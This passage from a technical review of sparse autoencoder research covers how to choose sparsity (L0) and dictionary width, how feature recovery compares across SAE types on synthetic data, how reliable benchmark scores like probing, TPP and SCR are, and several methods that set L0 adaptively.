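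Making the features more strongly correlated had a similar but milder effect. Most SAEs explained more of the variance, and F1 fell slightly. We would expect this if SAEs lower their error by mixing correlated features.

### The best L0 depends on the score

The true L0 of the data is 34, but an SAE with 4,096 latents can't represent every feature. Only about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active at once, so the right L0 for this width should be about 25, by the same reasoning as in the experiment with 25 latents and 50 features.

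*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later analysed such SAEs and found that F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for every kind except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at about 25 to 30. MCC rose gently with L0 or levelled off. Using F1 to choose L0 for a BatchTopK SAE would therefore give a value below 25, while using MCC might give one well above it.

The documentation attributes the better results at L0 = 20 to feature absorption. Absorption reduces the number of latents an SAE needs per activation, so an SAE with L0 = 25 has more active latents than it needs, and the extra ones presumably fire when their features are off. Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption, which may be why their best L0 is closer to the true value. If so, the best L0 depends on how much absorption an SAE has as well as on the data.

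Many Matryoshka latents rarely or never fired at L0 = 15, the low end of the range, even with an auxiliary loss designed to revive them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore attribute the Matryoshka SAEs' poor results at low L0 to dead latents rather than to the nested design.

### How much the narrow width matters

The main experiment uses SAEs of a single width, so it can't show how recovery changes with n. A separate test gives some idea of how much the missing latents reduce recovery. In a comment on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), the post's author describes training a decoder with 4,096 latents that received the features' true activations. Its MCC was only about 0.87, so even a perfect encoder wouldn't be enough to recover the feature directions accurately at this width.

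The likely cause is hedging. The 4,096 most common features include every feature in the top three levels of the hierarchy, but only 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the lowest level. Most parents of the lowest-level features therefore have children with no latents of their own.

The narrow width damages the latents' directions more than their timing. A logistic regression probe trained on the true labels gets an average F1 of 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contain nearly all the information needed to detect them. In the post, Anthropic's Claude, running experiments mostly on its own, designed an SAE that matched this score. Its MCC was 0.84, close to the 0.87 reached with a perfect encoder. The latents fired at almost exactly the right times, but their directions were still somewhat mixed, so a narrow SAE might be better for detecting concepts than for steering.

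One of Claude's changes was to start training with a high k and lower it gradually, which agrees with the earlier finding that starting high is safer. But Claude optimised its design for this one synthetic dataset, and the author suspects that some of the gain is specific to that dataset. Early results on language models were mixed.

### The right width and L0 can still give the wrong features

The sanity-check study removes the two problems described earlier as causes of wrong latents. Its SAEs have as many latents as there are features (3,200) and the true L0 (20), so neither number is too low. The features are also independent, so there are no correlations to cause hedging.

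*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests two versions of the data. In one, every feature appears in one in 160 activations. In the other, frequencies range from about one in 16 to one in 316,000. Feature strengths vary in the same way in both versions, so only the frequencies differ.

| Kind of SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
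| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With varied frequencies, all four kinds explained about 71%, although TopK recovered several times as many features as the others.

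When feature frequencies vary, the recovery percentages understate how much of the data the SAEs capture. Each feature counts equally, whether it is on once in 16 activations or once in 300,000, and the SAEs recovered mainly the most common ones. If the 43% that TopK recovered were exactly the most common features, they would account for almost 99% of all the times a feature is on. Under the same assumption, the 7% to 9% recovered by the other three SAEs would account for 50% to 59%. By this measure, TopK does quite well, but the other three still miss a large share.

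TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contain enough information to recover the features. TopK limits the number of active latents on every input, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU limit only the average. The study suggests that the stricter limit leaves training fewer ways to settle on a wrong dictionary. TopK's advantage here is surprising because BatchTopK recovered every feature in the 50-feature experiments, where the theory also favored it over TopK.

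An appendix describes TopK's success as an artifact of the simple setup, because TopK SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B scored about as well on standard tests when their decoder or encoder was partly random. But the similar scores don't show that TopK failed to find Gemma's features, because they could equally mean that the tests don't detect whether it found them.

The same group also trained its SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and got a different ranking from the benchmark's own. It measured the average cosine between each feature and the closest latent:

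| Kind of SAE | Similarity, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka ranked last here but first in the benchmark's own tests. The two groups used different training code and scored recovery differently. They probably also used different widths, since TopK explained 90% of the variance here at k = 20, more than in any of the benchmark's results with 4,096 latents. Rankings of SAE types on synthetic data evidently depend on details like these.

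For all four kinds, recovery was better at k = 100 than at k = 20, even though 100 is about three times the data's true L0 of 34. We can't tell where the peak is from only two values, and 20 is below the true L0. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an L0 far above the true value must be harmful.

### Is such heavy superposition realistic?

Packing 3,200 features into 100 dimensions makes it hard to tell which features are on. Suppose 20 features of equal strength are on, and an encoder measures the activation along the direction of a feature that is off. Overlap with the 20 active features produces a random reading with a typical size of √(20/100), or about 0.45 times the strength of an active feature. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would give a reading above the full strength of an active feature, which is the typical reading for a feature that is on. Even with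 the correct directions, a simple encoder that keeps the 20 highest readings would therefore make many mistakes. This may be why the correct dictionary isn't a good solution for most of these SAEs.

Whether language models have this problem depends on how we measure superposition. The last column of the table below assumes random directions, a billion features and 200 active features per token, roughly the L0 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for Gemma.

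| Measure of superposition | Sanity-check data | SynthSAEBench | Gemma 2 2B, under these assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the closest feature | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Typical reading for a feature that is off | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The sanity-check data are unrealistic by the first measure, because Gemma would need more than 10⁶⁰ features for random directions in its 2,304 dimensions to overlap this much. By the second measure, the data are only about one and a half times as noisy as Gemma, which is itself noisier than SynthSAEBench. The second measure seems more relevant to an encoder, because it accounts for how many features interfere at once.

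Neither comparison is conclusive, because real features aren't random directions and related concepts may overlap far more than unrelated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set the number of features, their correlations or their overlap to match a language model. The sanity-check study is best read as a counterexample showing that the right width and L0 don't guarantee the right latents, even when every feature is an independent direction.

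### When a wider dictionary stops finding more

If the true number of features is unknown, a researcher might widen the dictionary until the number of features found stops rising. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (December 2025) tested whether it stops in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons to solve three parity problems, which ask whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. This task needs only a limited number of features. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on the hidden neurons, using different L1 penalties.

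Instead of counting latents directly, they calculated an effective number of features:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where p_i is latent i's share of the total activation. Ten equally active latents give F = 10. If each of them splits into two latents that take turns firing, F rises to 20, so the measure detects needless splitting. A latent that hardly ever fires adds very little.

With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept rising across all the widths tested, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to the SAE splitting single features into finer and finer pieces. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether. The count therefore depends on the L1 coefficient as well as the width, and a plateau alone doesn't show that the coefficient is right. The experiment also didn't test whether the latents matched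 the features the networks use.

The plateau may not occur in TopK SAEs. Bereska and colleagues used tied SAEs with a plain ReLU. In the earlier experiment with four features, SAEs of this design did not learn latents for combinations of features. A TopK SAE with a small k can learn such latents, so it could keep using extra width for them.

### Which benchmark scores track recovery

Researchers can't calculate MCC for a language model, so they rely on indirect scores such as those in SAEBench. In May 2026, Chanin checked three of these scores on 35 SAEs (five kinds at seven values of L0) trained on SynthSAEBench data. The probing tasks were to detect whether a certain feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", was on. The other two scores, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR), are the latent-removal tests mentioned earlier for balanced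 Matryoshka SAEs. TPP measures selective removal, and SCR uses a misleading cue.

The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true recovery, where 1 means that both order the SAEs identically. All the tasks concern features among the 4,096 most common.

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 16 latents, single features | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing with 16 latents, combinations | 0.87 | 0.51 |
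| TPP, removing 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, removing 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR. With 10 latents removed, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 removed, both scores fell as SAEs on Gemma 2 2B were trained for longer. These problems weaken some of the evidence in earlier sections, because SAEBench's compromise of 50 to 150 active latents was based partly on both scores, and the case for balanced Matryoshka SAEs rested partly on TPP. They might also explain why the TPP and SCR results for those SAEs conflicted.

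Sparse probing did best, especially the version with 113 datasets, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had used to look for the right L0 in Gemma and Llama. On Gemma, repeating this test on the same SAE with a different random seed changed its accuracy by only about 0.002. However, probing can do little to distinguish good SAEs from each other. With 16 latents, almost every SAE on the synthetic data detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

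### What probing can show about L0

A probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires weakly when its feature is off does little harm to the score. Chanin suggests that this is why probing scores follow MCC, which tolerates a high L0, more closely than F1, which doesn't. Probing scores could therefore peak above the L0 at which latents fire most accurately. For Gemma, the peak at an L0 of about 200 is stronger evidence that much lower values are harmful than that 200 is the right value. The fall in BatchTopK scores above 200 is more significant, however, because it occurred even though probing penalizes extra firing only lightly.

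The correlations in the audit also mix differences between kinds of SAE with differences in L0. A score could have a high correlation in the table because it correctly ranks L1 SAEs below Matryoshka SAEs, even if it can't be used to find the best L0 for either. In some of the audit's smaller tests, which are closer to that problem, Chanin trained five SAEs with different L0s on each of three variants of the data. The SAEs' ranking by single-feature probing had correlations of 0.9 and 1.0 with their ranking by MCC in two variants, but zero in the variant where features were on half as often.

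Chanin doesn't count the zero as a failure of probing, because MCC in that variant changed direction as L0 rose. But searching for the best L0 means looking for this kind of turning point. Five SAEs are too few to show that probing generally misses such points, and a larger sweep on synthetic data could test this directly.

Probing also doesn't measure the quality of the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent had the wrong one, its probing score stayed at 0.88. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.75. In the sanity-check study's tests on Gemma, the best single latent predicted a concept with 72% accuracy in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 69% in one whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training. With more than 73,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

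## Methods that choose the number of active latents from the data

Finding a good L0 by training SAEs at many values takes a lot of compute, and on a language model it's unclear which score to use to choose the best one. Since 2024, several groups have proposed ways to set L0 from the data instead. In all of them, the researcher still sets some other number, such as an error tolerance, a loss weight or an average budget, and the resulting L0 usually depends on it.

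### Counting the bits in a description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once. For each token, the sender then transmits which latents are active and how strongly. By the principle of minimum description length, the best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits among those with a low enough error. Naming one of n latents takes log₂ n bits, and its rounded value takes B bits, so a token needs at most about

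$$\text{L0}\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

bits. A wider dictionary makes each active latent more expensive to name, but the SAE may need fewer of them.

For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for an SAE with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ n instead of adding the two. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits. The 25,000-latent SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin, and it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact.

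To choose between two SAEs this way, they must have about the same error. The formula fitted on GPT-4 provides a suitable pair:

| n | k | Predicted error | Bits per token, with B = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 64 | 0.37 | 64 × (7 + 17) = 1,536 |
| 524,288 | 32 | 0.37 | 32 × (7 + 19) = 832 |

The wider, sparser SAE needs far fewer bits. If we extrapolate the formula to k = 16, reaching the same error takes about 4 million latents but only about 460 bits. Minimizing bits on GPT-4 would therefore probably lead to the widest dictionary and smallest k that the compute budget allows. This is worrying because an SAE with too small a k can use its extra width to represent combinations of features.

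A more exact count of bits, based on how often each latent fires, gives some protection against such combinations. Suppose two features are each on in 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each feature, or three latents that never fire together: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both at once. If the features are independent, stating which latents are on takes 0.94 bits per input with two latents and 0.95 with three, so the correct dictionary has the shorter description despite its higher L0. If both features are on together in 5% of inputs, a correlation of 0.44, the three-latent dictionary has the shorter description, at 0.86 bits compared with 0.94. Choosing the shortest description therefore avoids a latent for the pair only when the correlation is weak.

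Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with different widths and values of L0 but the same squared error, 0.015. They then rounded the latents' values as coarsely as that error allowed, to about 5 bits each, and compared description lengths. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small dots, and wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the latents by eye, and the parts of a digit are much easier to recognize than those of an activation.

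Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method can't choose L0 for a given width. It compares only autoencoders with equal error, and at a fixed width error falls as L0 rises, so only one L0 matches the target error. A stricter target would give a higher L0, so whoever sets the target in effect chooses L0. The method also doesn't save any training, since it still requires a sweep, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge.

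### Matching the length of the activation

Approximate feature activation, or AFA, sets k separately for each input. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, start from Pythagoras' theorem. If the decoder directions have length one, an activation that the SAE reconstructs exactly satisfies

$$\lVert x \rVert^2 = \sum_i z_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i z_j \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

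If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the second sum is small, and the squares of the latents' values should add up to the squared norm of the activation. The SAE therefore sorts its latents by size and keeps adding them until their combined norm is as close as possible to the activation's. An extra loss term, the squared difference between the two norms, trains the SAE to make them match.

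The theoretical guarantee is weak. Lee and colleagues prove that the two squared norms differ by at most a fraction ε(n − 1) of the latents' squared norm, where n is the number of latents and ε is the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions. Their SAEs have 12,288 latents, so this fraction is below 1 only if no two directions have an absolute cosine above about 0.00008. Random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The approximation could still be good, because random overlaps have both signs and mostly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 5%. But features that often occur together may also have similar directions, and then the overlaps add up.

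The larger problem is the L0 that the method reaches. These are some of the results for layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

| Kind of SAE | L0 | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|
| AFA, loss weight 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.00019 |
| AFA, loss weight 1/32 (recommended) | 2,037 | 0.00016 |
| AFA, loss weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| AFA, loss weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32 | 0.065 |
| TopK, k = 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.00017 |

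Lee and colleagues emphasise that AFA's error at the recommended loss weight is as low as that of the best TopK SAEs. But its L0 at that weight is about 2,000, far above the model's 768 dimensions, so the error should be close to zero whatever the latents represent. At a loss weight of 1/128, AFA had twice the error of TopK with ten times as many active latents.

We should expect this rule to give a high L0. In the six-latent example at the start, where the activation is (2.0, −1.0, 0.3), the norms match exactly only if the SAE keeps all three positive latents, including the one with a value of 0.3. When the directions are perpendicular, the rule keeps even small components that are noise.

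The table also shows that the loss weight largely determines L0. Lee and colleagues do not explain why other weights do worse than 1/32. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the loss weight may control L0 and that the resulting L0 is much higher than people usually consider practical.

### Lowering L0 until decoder similarity stops falling

In the toy models of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, decoder similarity was lowest at the true L0, so they tried to minimise it during training. Every 100 steps, their procedure changes L0 by some amount δ and later checks how the similarity m, averaged over the last ten steps, has responded. The estimated slope and its adjusted version are

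$$g = \frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{\delta}, \qquad g' = g + 0.1\,|g|$$

Adam, a standard optimiser, then moves L0 in the direction that should reduce m. The adjustment matters where the curve is flat and g is mostly noise. Estimates of 0.010 and −0.010 become 0.011 and −0.009, so L0 drifts slowly downwards instead of wandering. Once L0 is too low, similarity rises clearly as L0 falls, and the optimiser pushes L0 back up. (The paper prints a minus sign in the adjustment, but Adam moves against the gradient, so a minus sign would make L0 drift upwards, contrary to the stated aim.)

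L0 has to start above the right value, because an SAE that spends time at too low an L0 may never fully recover. For the same reason, the procedure limits how far L0 can move at each step, usually to between 1 and 5 latents.

This works very well in toy models, where the similarity curve has a clear minimum, but it took a lot of tuning on language models. There, the curve is shallow near the best L0, similarity takes many steps to respond to a change, and each measurement is noisy, so L0 easily overshoots. The result depended heavily on the starting L0, the optimiser's learning rate, the size of the downward bias, and the limits on each step.

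Ordinary training could also distort the slope estimate. If similarity is falling only because the SAE is still learning, the latest change in L0 appears to have helped, whether it was an increase or a decrease. L0 then tends to keep moving in the same direction.

Even perfectly minimising similarity might not give the best L0, because at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B similarity was lowest at a higher L0 than the one where probing scores peaked.

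### JumpReLU near the true L0

JumpReLU SAEs sometimes reach the right L0 without any search. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the toy data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, using a recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties, and decoder similarity was also lowest in that range.

Anthropic's recipe replaces the count of active latents in the original JumpReLU loss with a smooth approximation:

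$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_i \tanh\big(4\, |z_i|\, \lVert w_i \rVert\big)$$

A latent whose decoder direction has length one adds 0.38 to the penalty at a value of 0.1, 0.96 at 0.5, and almost exactly 1 at 5. The penalty therefore counts latents with values above about 0.5 without shrinking them. A second, much smaller term revives dead latents by raising their values towards their thresholds. The recipe also lets gradients pass through the thresholds to the rest of the SAE, so the encoder and the thresholds can adjust to each other.

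L0 probably stays near 11 because of the toy data. The features are perpendicular and have strengths near 1, so if the dictionary is correct, removing the latent for an active feature raises the squared error by about 1 and lowers the penalty by λ, the penalty's weight. Adding an unnecessary latent raises the penalty by λ without reducing the error. The same number of active latents therefore minimises the loss for any λ between 0 and about 1. If feature strengths instead ranged continuously down to zero, a latent would reduce the loss only when the square of its feature's strength exceeded λ, and L0 would change steadily with λ.

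Language models may be closer to that case. On Gemma 2 2B, different penalties gave JumpReLU SAEs with widely different values of L0, so a plateau didn't determine which L0 to use. For its larger synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* used an automatic controller to adjust the penalty until the SAE reached a preselected L0, rather than relying on a plateau.

Separate thresholds may also help when features differ in strength. Suppose one latent has a value of about 5 when its feature is on and up to 1 when it's off, because of interference from other features. For a second latent with a fainter feature, the values are 0.6 and 0.2. Thresholds of 2 and 0.4 let each latent fire only when its feature is on. Any single threshold would silence the second latent or let the first fire on interference.

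A BatchTopK SAE can partly compensate with its encoder offsets. Subtracting 1 from the first latent's value would stop it firing on interference at a threshold of 0.4, but would also reduce the true value from 5 to 4. On Gemma, the offsets varied much more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs, which fits this explanation. However, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered features about equally well in *SynthSAEBench*, so separate thresholds don't always help much.

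### Budgets that vary from token to token

BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, and Cross-Layer TopK lets it vary between layers. Two newer designs predict the number for each input.

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, base it on how complex the text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation at the last token. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, predictions and ratings had a correlation of 0.72. The predicted complexity c sets k through a smooth curve:

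$$k = k_{\min} + (k_{\max} - k_{\min})\;\sigma\!\left(s\left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, s sets the curve's steepness, and k ranges from 20 to 320. Yao and colleagues report that their SAE has lower reconstruction error than seven other kinds at similar sparsity, on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

However, the training set contained only the last token of each of 250,000 texts, while many of the SAEs discussed above were trained on hundreds of millions of tokens. With 16,384 latents and k = 80, an average latent would fire on only about 1,200 different examples, so the results may not carry over to ordinary training. The method also assumes that complicated text needs more latents. This is plausible, but a rating of a whole text doesn't measure how many features are active on its last token. Yao and colleagues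 also chose the limits of 20 and 320 themselves, and these limits largely determined the average number of active latents.

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ratings by training a small network alongside the SAE to predict k. Ordinary TopK provides no gradient for k, so for most of training each latent gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to the predicted k. The SAE can then pass information through latents whose tiny weights barely count toward k. To prevent this, the last part of training freezes the small network and uses ordinary TopK.

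On image embeddings, the network assigned few latents to images of a single object on a plain background, and many to crowded scenes or images containing text. The number of latents probably depended on more than the image's meaning. Covering parts of an image with black rectangles lowered the number less than blurring them did, perhaps because the rectangles added sharp edges.

A penalty applies when the average predicted k exceeds a target. Since more latents almost always lower the error, the SAE uses most of that budget. *SoftSAE* therefore learns how to distribute latents between inputs, but a person still chooses the average. These are its results at a target of 40 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents:

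| Kind of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 40.0 | 85.7% | 0.28 |
| BatchTopK | 38.3 | 85.7% | 0.27 |
| SoftSAE | 36.7 | 84.6% | 0.23 |
| Matryoshka | 37.2 | 84.5% | 0.06 |

SoftSAE had slightly less absorption than BatchTopK but slightly worse reconstruction, and the small difference in L0 explains only a little of the gap. Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption far more with about the same error. The other evidence for SoftSAE on Gemma comes largely from TPP and SCR, the two scores that Chanin later recommended against. Training SoftSAE took about 6 hours instead of 2.5, and Stępień and colleagues warn that the soft selection becomes a bottleneck for dictionaries of around 65,000 latents. So far, predicting k for each token has shown little clear benefit over BatchTopK's simpler way of varying it.

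### Sparsity penalties added to TopK

Another approach is to keep k fixed but make the exact choice matter less. In June 2026, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, added one of two penalties to TopK SAEs. The first is an L1 penalty on only the latents that TopK doesn't select for an input, so it doesn't directly shrink the ones that do the reconstruction. The second penalises the ratio

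$$\frac{\lVert a \rVert_1}{\lVert a \rVert_2}$$

where a contains the latents' values before selection. The square of this ratio is an effective number of active latents, the same idea that Gao and colleagues used to measure how many logits a latent affects. Each input still keeps k latents under either penalty, but the second concentrates most of the activation in fewer of them.

Both penalties skip latents that TopK doesn't select for any input in the current batch. These latents receive no gradient from the reconstruction, so a penalty would only push them towards zero. Without this exception, the number of dead latents in one SAE rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

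All the tests used image encoders. Jacquier and colleagues measured monosemanticity by how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, according to the same encoder. With k = 32 on the ImageNet photo collection, the average scores were:

| Image encoder | Plain TopK | L1 penalty on unselected latents | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
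| ViT trained on labelled images | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |

Across two datasets and three values of k, the variance explained never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and often rose. This is partly because Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximise monosemanticity without making the reconstruction worse. The gains were large for only one of the three encoders.

Like Multi-TopK, the penalties also reduced the overfitting to k that Gao and colleagues had seen. When more latents were kept after training than during it, the error of a plain TopK SAE on CLIP rose, while the error with either penalty stayed almost flat. When fewer were kept, only the ratio penalty helped.

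Being able to change k after training doesn't show which k to train with, and neither does the monosemanticity score. For plain TopK on the third encoder, the score fell from 0.346 at k = 32 to 0.155 at k = 128, so choosing k by this score would always lead to the smallest value tested. Nobody has yet tested on synthetic data whether these penalties also make the latents' directions less sensitive to a wrong k.
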